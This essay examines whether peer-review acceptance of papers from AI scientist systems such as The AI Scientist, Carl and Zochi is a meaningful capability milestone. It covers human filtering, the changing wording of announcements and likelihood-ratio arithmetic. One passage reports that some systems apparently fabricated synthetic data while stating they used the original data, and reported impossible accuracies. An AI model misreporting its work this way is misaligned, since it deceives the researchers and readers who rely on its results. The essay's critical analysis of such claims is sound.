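# Peer-review acceptance as a capability milestone for AI scientist systems

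## AI scientist systems, peer review and what a milestone is for

An AI scientist system is software built on language models and designed to take a research project from idea to written paper with little human help. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. Undark's magazine article *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* also describes Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute, and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Carl and The AI Scientist do machine learning research, where an experiment is a computer program. Robin searched the medical literature for a drug to treat a cause of vision loss and proposed experiments to test it.

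Since 2025, companies have announced that papers from AI scientist systems passed peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some people cite these acceptances as a sign that AI is starting to automate research. Whether they are right depends partly on what the systems do and how conferences handle papers.

### From idea to paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist step by step. A person names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model generates a growing list of research directions, each with a title, a reason the idea is interesting and a plan for experiments. The software looks up each idea in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any that are too close to published work.

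The system then writes code and runs experiments. One version starts from code written by a human, while the other writes its own and tries many variants in parallel, arranged as a tree. Each node is one attempt, with a plan, a script, results and plots. If the script crashes, the software marks the node as buggy and may return to repair it. If it runs, a model that can read images checks the plots for faults such as unclear labels. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage.

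To write the paper, a model fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes on the experiments, and searches the literature over 20 rounds for work to cite. Finally, the system reviews its own paper. An automated reviewer, a language-model system that scores papers as a conference reviewer would, writes five reviews and then a summary verdict.

In one run that Lu and colleagues show, the system worked on an ordinary problem, which is that neural networks tend to learn the easiest cue in their data. If most of the sevens in a set of handwritten digits are red, for example, a network may learn the colour and never the shape. The system proposed that slowing down the learning of such quickly learned features might make the network less dependent on them. It built a colour-biased version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran a first test. In later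 nodes, it evened out the combinations of colour and digit so that no group was empty, tuned the strength of the slowdown, fixed a training crash, and added two more image collections, CelebA and Waterbirds. It finished with ablations, which are repeat experiments with one ingredient changed, such as the length of the warm-up period. A supervisor might give a project of about this size to a new graduate student.

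Failures occur at every step. Lu and colleagues list naive ideas, code that does not implement the idea, errors in the experiments and inaccurate citations among the common ones. That version used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so newer systems may well fail less often.

### How a machine-learning conference decides

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The best known are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

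To submit the paper on coloured digits to ICML in 2026, someone would have had to send it by 28 January, with no more than eight pages of main text. They would also have had to leave out the authors' names, because authors and reviewers may not know each other's identities. ICML lets human authors use language models for research and writing but holds them responsible for all of the content, and NeurIPS (2026) has a rule that "agents and LLMs cannot be authors".

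Three or four people then read the paper; ICML aims for three. According to ICML's FAQ, a reviewer needs the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Many review because the conference requires it of people who submit papers. Each reviews five or six papers, and in 2026 they had four weeks to do so.

ICML reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness is whether the paper's methods and evidence support its claims, and presentation, which NeurIPS calls clarity, covers the writing. Reviewers also give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), where 4 is a weak accept, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3, "fairly confident", means the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

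The authors see the reviews and may reply, but may not upload a revised paper. Reviewers can change their scores after reading the reply. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, then weighs the discussion, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends a decision. NeurIPS tells its area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to discuss their decisions with a senior area chair. ICML sent out its decisions on 30 April.

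Acceptance is a venue's decision after peer review, and a good score alone does not amount to it. The difference matters more now that software also scores papers. *ScientistTwo* (2026), written by the developers of a newer AI scientist system, reports that the system's papers scored higher than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025, but the scores came from two automated reviewers.

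Luck plays a part in the human decisions as well. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. The groups disagreed on 25.9% of the papers, and on 57% of the accepted papers (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre, Sinha and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*).

All of this describes the main track, a conference's central programme, which accepts about a quarter to a third of submissions. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on one theme that have their own organisers and reviewers and accept most submissions. Lu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 70% for the ICLR 2025 workshop to which they sent papers, against 32% for that year's main track. Workshops also have a different purpose, and NeurIPS describes workshop submissions as a place for ideas that may be "only partially supported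 or in progress". An announcement that a paper "was accepted at ICLR" could refer to either the main track or a workshop.

### Reviewers rarely run the code

A paper about coloured digits rests on a few scripts that reviewers could in principle rerun, but they seldom do. ICML and NeurIPS encourage authors to attach code but let reviewers decide whether to open it. When Pineau and colleagues surveyed reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, they reported in 5,298 responses that the authors had provided code. In 2,255 of these (43%), the reviewer reported looking at the code, which is a much weaker check than running it, and in 1,315 the code had helped with the review.

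That survey is seven years old, but Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe much the same habit today: reviewers browse the code for details missing from the paper and do not evaluate it, which they blame on the workload. They propose that reviewers rerun only the script that computes the final metrics, but even this took five experienced reviewers between 45 minutes and an hour for a longer script. By their count, only 40% to 50% of published papers at the main conferences come with public code. Things look similar outside machine learning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert credited an AI reviewer with finding a serious problem in a paper's code and remarked that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code".

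Reviewers who score a paper's soundness are in practice judging its text. They ask whether the experiments, as described, would support the conclusions, and trust that the authors ran them that way. With human authors, reputation and the fear of exposure support that trust. Software has neither, though the people who submit its papers do.

Conferences have begun to use AI in reviewing as well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that at AAAI-26, a large general AI conference, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review. ICML is more cautious. Its *LLM Policy* bars some reviewers from using language models at all, while others may use them to understand a paper and polish a review but may not delegate the judgement. When a company reports an acceptance "by human reviewers", someone can therefore check the claim, and such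 claims will need checking more often.

### What a milestone is for

A capability milestone is an observable event that people treat as a sign that AI systems have gained a certain ability. Lu and colleagues call their own result a milestone "in the centuries-long scientific endeavour". Forecasters look for such events because research automation, meaning AI doing work that researchers would otherwise do, is gradual and mostly unobserved.

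A driving test shows what makes an event useful in this way. Few people who cannot drive pass it, the pass is a dated record that a stranger can look up, and it comes before the years on the road that an insurer wants to predict. The test would be useless to the insurer if most non-drivers passed it, or if drivers took it only when they retired.

Acceptance at a selective venue compares reasonably well with the driving test on difficulty. A workshop that accepts 70% of submissions sets a much lower bar, although a page of nonsense would have less than a 70% chance, because that rate applies to papers that researchers thought worth submitting.

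Peer-review acceptance is only partly observable as a milestone. Outsiders can easily verify the decision, since ICML and NeurIPS publish the reviews of accepted papers, but they can't easily verify who or what did the research. The named authors are always people, and outsiders learn that software produced the paper only if those authors disclose it. The public therefore sees only the acceptances that companies choose to announce.

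The milestone's weakest point is its timing. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research need not submit the results to a conference, so automation could be well under way before any acceptance that people would recognise as a milestone. Systems could also write publishable papers for years before anyone relies on them for research that matters. Nobody has yet established which will happen first.

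### Three claims that rest on one event

People use an acceptance to support at least three different claims, and often slide from one to the next without noticing.

The most modest claim is that the system can write an acceptable paper. An acceptance is direct evidence of this, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers, one of which scored above the workshop's threshold, and they conclude that the system does not yet reach even workshop standard consistently.

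A larger claim is that the system can do research. For that, its findings have to be true, new and worthwhile, and they have to come from a process that would work again. Since reviewers judge the text, a paper can be accepted for its writing even when its experiments don't support its claims. Undark reports a test by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues. The researchers added noise to a task's data that made an accuracy of 95% impossible, but a later version of The AI Scientist reported 95% and sometimes 100%.

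Research also includes choosing what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two papers to review what AI agents had produced in their place. On a six-point scale, the agents' papers got a 2 and a 1. The reviewers complained of poorly motivated experiments, no novel contribution and impenetrable prose. Two papers is a very small sample, and people assessing attempts at their own projects are hardly neutral. Still, most of the faults they named were in judging what is worth doing, and a reviewer can miss such faults when the paper reads smoothly.

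The largest claim is that research is being automated. That depends on how much of researchers' work AI does and how this affects the pace of research, and a single accepted paper is very weak evidence about either. The system might cost more than a graduate student, need a person to sort its output, or work only where experiments run on a computer, as The AI Scientist does. Automation can also happen without any such acceptance. If AI writes all the code for a project and a human writes the paper, AI has done a good part of the work, but the conference receives an ordinary submission. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), a post from the Toronto institute where one of the researchers is on the faculty, moves in a few paragraphs from one workshop paper to "a second scientific revolution". Each step in that argument might turn out to be right, but the acceptance is evidence only for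 the beginning of it.

### The case for using peer review

Still, people had good reason to use peer review as a test, because it is external. The company does not pick the reviewers or write their questions, and conflict-of-interest rules keep its colleagues and recent co-authors away from the paper. Companies usually test their own models on tasks they selected, and outsiders have to take the setup on trust. In peer review, other people decide whether to accept the paper, using procedures that existed before the system did.

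Peer review also applies the standard that human researchers face, with the same form and the same possibility of rejection. Lu and colleagues call blind review of this kind "perhaps the ultimate and fairest test" of their system. Anyone who thinks the standard is too low has to explain why it is good enough for the human papers in the same programme. Peer review also tests the whole research process at once, whereas a benchmark for coding or literature search measures one step. A paper can fail because of a dull idea, a bad baseline or a muddled explanation.

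Finally, peer review is harder to overfit than a fixed benchmark. Once a benchmark's questions or close variants of them enter a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Conference reviewers change from paper to paper and expect each one to contribute something new, so a system cannot pass by reproducing what they accepted last year. This protection is only partial, because conferences publish their criteria. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer uses the NeurIPS guidelines, so developers can select for what reviewers reward before any human reads the paper. These are the conditions for Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people or systems optimise for it.

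## Establishing what an acceptance announcement reports

Peer review takes place outside the company, but the announcement comes from inside it, and a headline leaves out a great deal. Seven questions recover most of what is missing:

1. Which venue reviewed the paper, and was it the main track or a workshop?
2. How many papers did the system generate, how many did people submit, and how many did the venue accept?
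3. Who chose the submissions, and on what grounds?
4. What else did people do, from setting the topic to polishing the text?
5. Which stage of review did the paper reach?
6. What did the reviewers know about where the paper came from?
7. What errors did anyone find afterwards?

Acceptances are counted against all the papers generated, including those never submitted. An announcement that gives only the number submitted leaves out the larger part of that total.

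Sakana AI's 2025 result is a good case to practise on because the company and its academic partners have described it several times, not always in the same way.

### Three papers for a workshop on negative results

Sakana AI submitted papers written by The AI Scientist-v2, the version that writes its own code, to an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The workshop covers the limitations of deep learning and welcomes reports of ideas that did not work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the company chose this workshop for its broad scope, since most workshops keep to one narrow topic.

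The need for consent also narrowed Sakana's choice of workshop. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland who was organising a different ICLR workshop, wrote that Sakana had asked the organisers to take part in its experiment and that they had refused. So the company approached at least two workshops and submitted to one that agreed. Organisers who welcome such an experiment are not a random sample, though this may have made no difference to the scores.

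The three papers were among 43 submissions. One of them, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", received scores of 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6, an average of 6.33. The system had tried to make neural networks better at handling new combinations of familiar parts by changing how they are trained, and the paper reported that this had not worked.

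Sakana AI expected the complaint that a workshop for failed ideas is an easy target, and answered that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. That is a fair point about science, but it helps less in measuring what the system can do, because a system whose methods mostly fail has plenty of material for such a workshop. A negative result is also convincing only if the method got a fair trial, with correct code and sensible settings, and a reviewer who reads only the text can hardly check that.

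Lu and colleagues place the paper in the top 45% of submissions, or about 19th out of 43. A workshop with a 70% acceptance rate would accept about 30 of these. If the organisers selected strictly by score, the paper ranked above the 13 or so they rejected and about 11 of those they accepted. Scientific American reported a judgement that the paper was mediocre, which is roughly what one would expect from that rank.

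The other two papers fell short, so the system succeeded once in three submissions. Sakana AI and the organisers had agreed in advance on three submissions to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and the company picked them from a larger output. Lu and colleagues refer readers to their supplementary information for details of the selection, which is where to look for the number of papers and abandoned projects behind it. Without that number, one success in three is weak evidence of how often the system writes a paper of this quality.

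### What people chose and what they did

In 2025 Sakana AI said its researchers "merely gave" its AI system "the broad topic", then looked at the generated papers and submitted what they thought were the top three, taking diversity and quality into account.

The account published in Nature a year later shows human involvement much earlier in the process. Lu and colleagues write that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", which covers ideas and experiments as well as finished papers. They give three criteria for the final choice: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right.

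Lu and colleagues defend the filtering by arguing that, without it, the software would still have produced the same three papers, only alongside others and at a greater total cost. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that people wrote part of the papers. They also state that nobody modified the ideas, the code or the text.

But the counterfactual doesn't help us judge how good the system is. Without the filter, somebody would still have had to pick three papers from a larger pile, and three picked at random would probably have done worse. The second criterion matters most because a mismatch between the code and the idea may not show in the text. Team members checked for mismatches before the reviewers saw the papers, so the reviewers' scores apply to papers whose code a human had already vetted. Anyone who runs the same software without that check should expect weaker papers.

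People also influenced the experiments. Sakana AI reviewed the code to make sure that the results were reproducible, and it "encouraged" the system to repeat each experiment selected for the paper several times. A human therefore made the methodological judgement that one run was not enough, although supervisors do much the same for students without being credited with writing the thesis.

### How far the review went

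The reviewers scored the paper, but the organisers did no meta-review because Sakana AI had arranged beforehand to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome. In a footnote to its announcement, the company defined "passing peer-review" as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and it acknowledged that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper.

Strictly speaking, the paper was not accepted. It scored above the usual threshold and was then withdrawn. Lu and colleagues add that, according to the organisers, the workshop would in all likelihood have accepted it. That is easy to believe given its scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the missing final decision probably changed nothing, but it does matter for forecasts that depend on whether the paper was accepted.

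The withdrawal happened because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for publishing automated research, and the team did not want to set a precedent. This was considerate, but it also deprived outsiders of their easiest check, because the papers and their reviews do not appear on OpenReview, the public site where ICLR handles its submissions. Sakana AI instead put the three papers online with its own reviews of them and invited readers to judge for themselves.

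The reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, so they could put the chance for any given paper at about 7%. It's hard to say whether this knowledge raised or lowered scores, because it may have made some reviewers more suspicious and others more curious or generous.

### Errors that came to light afterwards

Sakana AI's researchers reviewed the three papers themselves, as if for the main ICLR conference, and concluded that none was good enough for it. They found citation errors that they called embarrassing. For example, the system credited the LSTM, a type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

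This verdict deserves more weight than most of a company's reports about its own product, because it goes against the company's interest and the people who gave it had gone through the code.

Outside tests of the same version have found worse faults than a wrong citation. According to Undark, The AI Scientist-v2 and a second system, Agent Laboratory, seemed at times to make up a synthetic dataset, analyze it, and state in the final paper that they had used the original data. This probably explains the impossible accuracies that Nihar Shah's group got from the software. There is no evidence that this happened in the workshop paper, and Sakana's code review was meant to catch such problems. Still, a check for errors found afterwards has to cover other output from the same software as well as the accepted paper.

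### How the wording changed in a year

The developers' March 2025 announcement and their March 2026 Nature paper differ on several of these points.

| Point | Sakana AI, March 2025 | Lu and colleagues, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result | "passed the peer-review process at a workshop" | "passed the first round of peer review for a workshop" |
| Human selection | People picked three finished papers | People filtered the outputs at each stage |
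| Grounds for the choice | Quality and diversity | Fit with the workshop, correct and working code, formatting |
| The missing decision | The organisers could in theory have rejected the paper | The organisers would in all likelihood have accepted it |
| The team's own verdict | All three may qualify for a workshop, none for the main track | One meets the bar for a workshop, none for the main track |

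Most of the changes narrowed the claim. "First round" is the biggest improvement, because a careful reader can infer from it that there was a later round. But Lu and colleagues do not use the phrase consistently, and elsewhere in the same paper they write that one of the three submissions "was accepted".

*AI scientists are changing research* (2026), published in the Gambian newspaper The Point, reprints the editorial that Nature ran with the paper. Nature's editors wrote that peer review had led the team to describe the system's weaknesses more fully, include more ethical considerations, and tone down their original statements about automating the entire research process, since humans had helped to filter the outputs. These changes are relative to the team's preprint, first posted in 2024. Anyone who cites an acceptance from a preprint or a company post should check for a later reviewed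 version, because the qualifications may appear only there.

The editors also made a mistake when they wrote that The AI Scientist "produced three papers". It produced more than three, and people submitted three of them. A reader of the editorial would take those three to be the system's full output.

Later accounts dropped the qualifications again. Two days after the paper came out online, the University of British Columbia said in a news release, *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), that the system carried out research "all without the assistance of humans". Scientific American wrote of a paper produced "without human involvement". In July the Vector Institute left out the "first round" and called the result the first fully AI-authored paper to clear "formal academic scrutiny". In its post on the Nature paper, Sakana AI called the workshop's review "rigorous" and reported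 that the paper had scored higher than 55% of the human-authored ones, which is the rank given earlier restated as the share of papers that scored lower.

Nature accepted a paper that people wrote about the system. The workshop's reviewers scored a different paper, which the system wrote. Some commentators have confused the two and described an AI-written paper appearing in Nature, which would be a far greater achievement than the real one.

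### Carl: three acceptances out of four

Autoscience Institute announced its acceptances in the same season, and they appear stronger. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 workshops considered four papers by the company's system, Carl, and the organisers accepted three. Autoscience later reported another acceptance, for a full-length workshop paper. In it, Carl trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states, to predict from the first few words of a request whether the model would refuse it. The reported accuracy was 93.1%.

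Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, lists three advantages that Autoscience claimed for Carl over Sakana: a higher acceptance rate (three in four against one in three), papers that had gone through meta-review, and submission to standard workshops rather than a niche one for negative results.

The point about meta-review is right, and Carl's record is the stronger of the two on the stage of review. The other two points are less well supported. Sakana AI wrote in a footnote to its own announcement that an unnamed group had submitted partly AI-generated papers to the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025. According to Sakana, that track had lower requirements than most workshops and aimed to be inclusive. Reviewers on average recommended rejecting the group's papers, but the organisers accepted them. Humans had written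 the related-work section, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting.

The group was probably Autoscience, which fits the timing and the known human input, but Sakana doesn't name it and, as a competitor, had reasons to stress the differences. If so, Sakana had scores above the threshold but no acceptance, while Autoscience had acceptances despite scores that suggested rejection. Comparing three in four with one in three would then mean little, because the venues used different criteria.

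Undark reports only that the first four papers had "varying levels of human input." Autoscience said that people made minor edits to the citations and formatting of the full-length paper. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the company had improved Carl in between, but they do not support the claim that Carl wrote four accepted papers alone.

It is harder to determine how many papers Autoscience generated to get its submissions. Eliot Cowan, the company's founder, told Buntz in April 2025 that it sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. In R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, he later described having 100 systems work independently towards the same goal and "taking the best of the results". If the company had picked its conference papers this way, an acceptance would reflect the best of a hundred attempts, and any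 comparison with a human researcher should include the cost of the other 99. Cowan was not describing the 2025 submissions, so whether Carl's papers were selected this way is a question for Autoscience.

Carl's papers had a cleaner test in one respect, because the reviewers did not know that any of the papers came from software and so judged them as they would have judged a person's. However, nobody had asked the reviewers for their consent.

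### Zochi: from workshops to a main conference

Intology, a third company, also claimed that ICLR 2025 workshops had accepted papers by its system, Zochi. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither Intology nor Autoscience had told the conference's leaders about their AI-generated papers. Intology advertised the results on X, writing that its papers had "received unanimously positive reviews" and that reviewers had praised a "clever idea".

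Later that year the company announced that the main conference of ACL 2025 had accepted a paper by Zochi. The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a leading venue for research on language processing. This is the strongest of the 2025 claims in terms of venue. Sakana's team had judged that none of its three papers would be accepted to a main track.

A better venue does not answer the other questions. Anyone citing the ACL paper still needs to know from Intology how many projects Zochi ran before this one, who chose it for submission, and what people changed in the text and figures. These answers matter more for a main-track paper than for a workshop paper. If a main track accepts about a quarter of submissions, a company with a dozen reasonable candidates and a good editor can expect to get one accepted eventually.

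### Claims and rejections in 2026

Some later claims refer to the main track even though no conference made a decision. *ScientistTwo*, from Google Cloud AI Research, claims on its project page that the system's papers "clear the acceptance bar of top-tier AI venues". The evidence is the ratings from the two automated reviewers, which averaged 7.5 and 5.7 out of 10, so the acceptance bar is a software estimate.

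They do at least report how many attempts they made. They took 107 research problems from recent publications at top venues and report that the system beat the best human result on 86. The project page offers 86 papers, so it is worth checking whether the average ratings cover all 107 attempts or only the successful ones.

FARS (Fully Automated Research System), built by the company Analemma, comes closer to a full count of a system's output. Tang, Hu and colleagues complain that most evidence about automated research comes from selected examples or from topics that humans framed. In its first public deployment, FARS produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics within AI, and the developers kept the proposals, code, logs and results so that others could audit them. These papers and records are not acceptances, but sending reviewers a random sample of the 166 would reveal more about the system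 than sending them its developers' three favourites.

FARS was also involved in the best-known failure of the year. Benjamin Skuse, a journalist for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, wanted to see how a journal would handle AI-generated papers, so he arranged a test with IEEE Access, which has the same publisher. According to a Taiwanese news report, *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026), he first got the consent of the journal's executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, and then gave her two manuscripts about optical solitons, pulses of light that hold their shape as they travel.

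For the first, Skuse had the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini write up a study that nobody had done. HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革* reports that this took more than 20 prompts and that he switched chatbots when one refused a request. The result looked professional, but Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher at Roma Tre University who had worked with Skuse before, found too many abbreviations in the abstract and some doubtful physics. The journal's checks were more decisive, with one tool flagging 12 references as invented and another unable to verify 24.

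Skuse produced the second manuscript with FARS, which took 21 minutes to write a research proposal and finished the whole paper within a day. This time the software had run actual computations, although nobody has independently verified them. Mahoney found no invented references, but she said the journal would reject the paper because it relied heavily on preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the integrity tools had missed.

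No reviewer saw either paper in this test, although reports often say that the journal rejected both, and HeadTopics concludes that it is still hard to deceive a publisher's automated checks or its reviewers. Both papers stopped at the checks that a journal makes before it sends a manuscript out for review, so the test doesn't show how reviewers would have judged them. Mahoney also knew what she had been given, and an editor who knows that software produced a paper will look at its figures more closely than usual.

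The comparison between the two manuscripts is the more useful result. A tool that looks for fake references caught the chatbots' paper but would have missed the FARS paper. A person spotted the FARS paper by a fault in its plots, which newer software could well fix. Disclosure was just as unreliable. IEEE Access requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and code, but Skuse listed himself as the author and deleted FARS's statement that an automated research system had produced the manuscript.

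| System | Where the papers went | What happened | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | One ICLR 2025 workshop | Three submitted, one scored above the threshold, all withdrawn before a decision | Set the topic, filtered outputs at each stage, checked the code |
| Carl, first papers (2025) | ICLR 2025 workshops | Three of four accepted | Varying levels of input |
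| Carl, full-length paper (2025) | An ICLR 2025 workshop | Accepted | Minor edits to citations and formatting, according to Autoscience |
| Zochi (2025) | ICLR 2025 workshops, then the ACL 2025 main conference | Accepted, according to Intology | To be established with Intology |
| *ScientistTwo* (2026) | Two automated reviewers | Average ratings above those of accepted main-track papers | Supplied the research problems |
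| ChatGPT and Gemini (2026) | IEEE Access | Stopped before peer review | More than 20 prompts, and assembly of the text |
| FARS (2026) | IEEE Access | Stopped before peer review | Set the theme, removed the disclosure |

The table probably makes the systems look better than they are, since companies choose which results to announce. The failures in it are public because Sakana reported its own and a journalist looked for failures.

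### Was it research or advertising?

The companies gave reasonable arguments for submitting to human reviewers. Sakana AI argued that researchers need to study the quality of AI-generated science, and that one of the best ways is to submit a small sample, with permission, to the same peer review as human work. Cowan told Buntz that peer review builds credibility for automated researchers "just like human scientists build credibility" and contributes to the scientific community. He also said he had not yet seen a fully automated review system he trusted.

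Several academics objected that these companies were using reviewers' free labour for marketing. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, complained that the companies were using peer-reviewed venues as their human evaluations although "no one consented to providing this free labor". Panda thought that submitting AI-generated papers without letting organisers refuse them disrespected reviewers' time. Alexander Doria, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, wanted a regulated company or a public agency to evaluate AI-generated studies for a fee, using paid researchers.

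The critics have a good case against Intology and Autoscience on consent, and a weaker one against Sakana, which asked permission first, accepted a refusal and withdrew its papers. They are right about all three companies' publicity. Intology quoted its reviewers in a promotional post. The news story about Autoscience's $14 million funding round opens with the peer-review claim about Carl. Sakana put "First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication" in the title of an announcement about a paper it had withdrawn before publication.

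Commercial motives affect which results companies publicize and how they phrase them, so the seven questions matter most for the announcements that sound most impressive. A commercial motive does not make an acceptance false, and people who sell things often run honest tests.

Asking for consent also weakens the evidence, which the critics did not discuss. Reviewers who know about the experiment may score differently, and if organisers can refuse, the company can use only the venues that agree. Doria's paid evaluators would avoid the second problem and, unlike volunteers, would have time to run the code. But they would not be ordinary reviewers judging an ordinary submission, which was the appeal of using peer review.

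How much reviewer time AI-generated papers take depends on how many are submitted. TechCrunch cites a Nature survey in which 40% of academics said they spend two to four hours on a review. At that rate, with three reviewers each, Sakana's three papers took 18 to 36 hours of volunteers' time. Reviewing all 166 papers from the FARS deployment would take about 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and conferences already struggle to find reviewers. NeurIPS alone received 17,491 submissions in 2024, up from 12,345 the year before.

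## Calculating how much an acceptance should change a forecast

Once the facts of an announcement are clear, a forecaster still has to decide how far to move. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

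Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is strong and an 80% chance that it is weak, which makes the odds 1 to 4. If a strong system is twice as likely as a weak one to produce the announced result, the odds become 2 to 4, and the chance that the system is strong rises to 33%. If strong and weak systems are equally likely to produce the result, the forecast stays at 20%.

The calculation requires pass rates for "strong" and "weak". The rates assumed here (70%, 27%, 20% and 10%) are illustrative and were not measured on any real system.

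### Three papers at a workshop

Suppose a workshop accepts 70% of submissions, like the one Sakana AI used. Each paper from a strong system has a 70% chance of acceptance, the same as the average submission, and each paper from a weak system has a 20% chance. Each system submits three papers, and the decisions are independent.

| Papers accepted, out of three | Strong system (70%) | Weak system (20%) | Likelihood ratio |
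| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.03 | 0.51 | 19 for the weak system |
| Exactly one | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2 for the weak system |
| Exactly two | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.6 for the strong system |
| All three | 0.34 | 0.01 | 43 for the strong system |
| At least one | 0.97 | 0.49 | 2 for the strong system |

A reader who sees only the headline "AI-written paper passes peer review" learns that at least one paper was accepted, and should double the odds that the system is strong. This raises a 20% forecast to 33%. A reader who also learns that the company submitted three papers and two failed should instead halve the original odds, which lowers the forecast from 20% to 11%.

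Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reached a similar view without doing the arithmetic. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, she said that a mediocre graduate student would surely get one paper in three into a venue with a 70% acceptance rate. One success in three best fits a pass rate of one in three, but it doesn't rule out a better system. An author whose papers pass at 70% would still get one or none of three accepted about 22% of the time.

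Carl's record is much stronger evidence on the same assumptions. Undark reports three acceptances out of four, which has a probability of 0.41 at a 70% pass rate and 0.03 at 20%. The ratio is 16, enough to raise a forecast from 20% to 80%. But the calculation tests Carl together with the people who worked on its papers, and it applies one workshop's acceptance rate to venues that may have been easier.

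### One paper or ten at a main conference

ICML 2026 is a reasonable benchmark for the main track. *ICML 2026 Review* (Xu, 2026), a company post that cites the conference's official numbers, reports 6,352 acceptances from 23,918 submissions, or 26.6%. I therefore assume that the strong system's papers pass at the average rate, rounded to 27%, and the weak system's at 10%.

If a company submits one paper and the conference accepts it, the likelihood ratio is 0.27 divided by 0.10, or 2.7. That raises a 20% forecast to about 40%.

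Now suppose the company submits ten papers and announces only the first acceptance. The chance of at least one acceptance is 0.96 for the strong system and 0.65 for the weak one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5 and the forecast rises only to 27%. With more submissions, the ratio soon approaches 1 and an announced acceptance barely changes the forecast.

| Papers submitted | Strong system gets at least one in | Weak system gets at least one in | Likelihood ratio |
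| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, estimated for Scientific American that the system took 15 hours and about $140 to produce a passable paper, so fifty papers would cost about $7,000. Conferences have started to limit submissions. ICLR will allow each author at most 20 in 2027, and only one if the author has never published at a major AI conference. Even at the limit of 20, one announced success would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and a company can exceed that limit by spreading its papers across several employees.

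Choosing among drafts before submission has a similar effect. Suppose a company generates ten papers and submits one. If its staff can predict reviewers' decisions perfectly, the ratio is 1.5, the same as if they had submitted all ten. If they choose at random, it is 2.7. For real staff, the ratio is somewhere in between.

Companies often don't say how many papers they submitted, so the forecaster has to average over guesses. If one paper and ten papers are equally likely, the ratio is 1.6. That is much closer to the ratio for ten papers (1.5) than to the ratio for one (2.7), because a company that submits ten papers is more likely to have an acceptance to announce.

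Reporting every submission and acceptance is better for everyone except a company with a poor record. If the company reports exactly one acceptance in ten submissions, the probability of that result is 0.16 for the strong system and 0.39 for the weak one, which favors the weak system by 2.4 to 1.

### How many submissions an estimate needs

The 2025 results are nearly useless for estimating a system's pass rate. One success in three gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 79% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. The interval is roughly the range of pass rates that fit the result without unusual luck. A stricter method gives 1% to 91%. For Carl's three in four, Wilson's method gives 30% to 95%. The two Wilson intervals overlap so much that the records don't establish which system's papers pass more often, even before accounting for venues and human editing.

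The number of decisions needed depends on the question:

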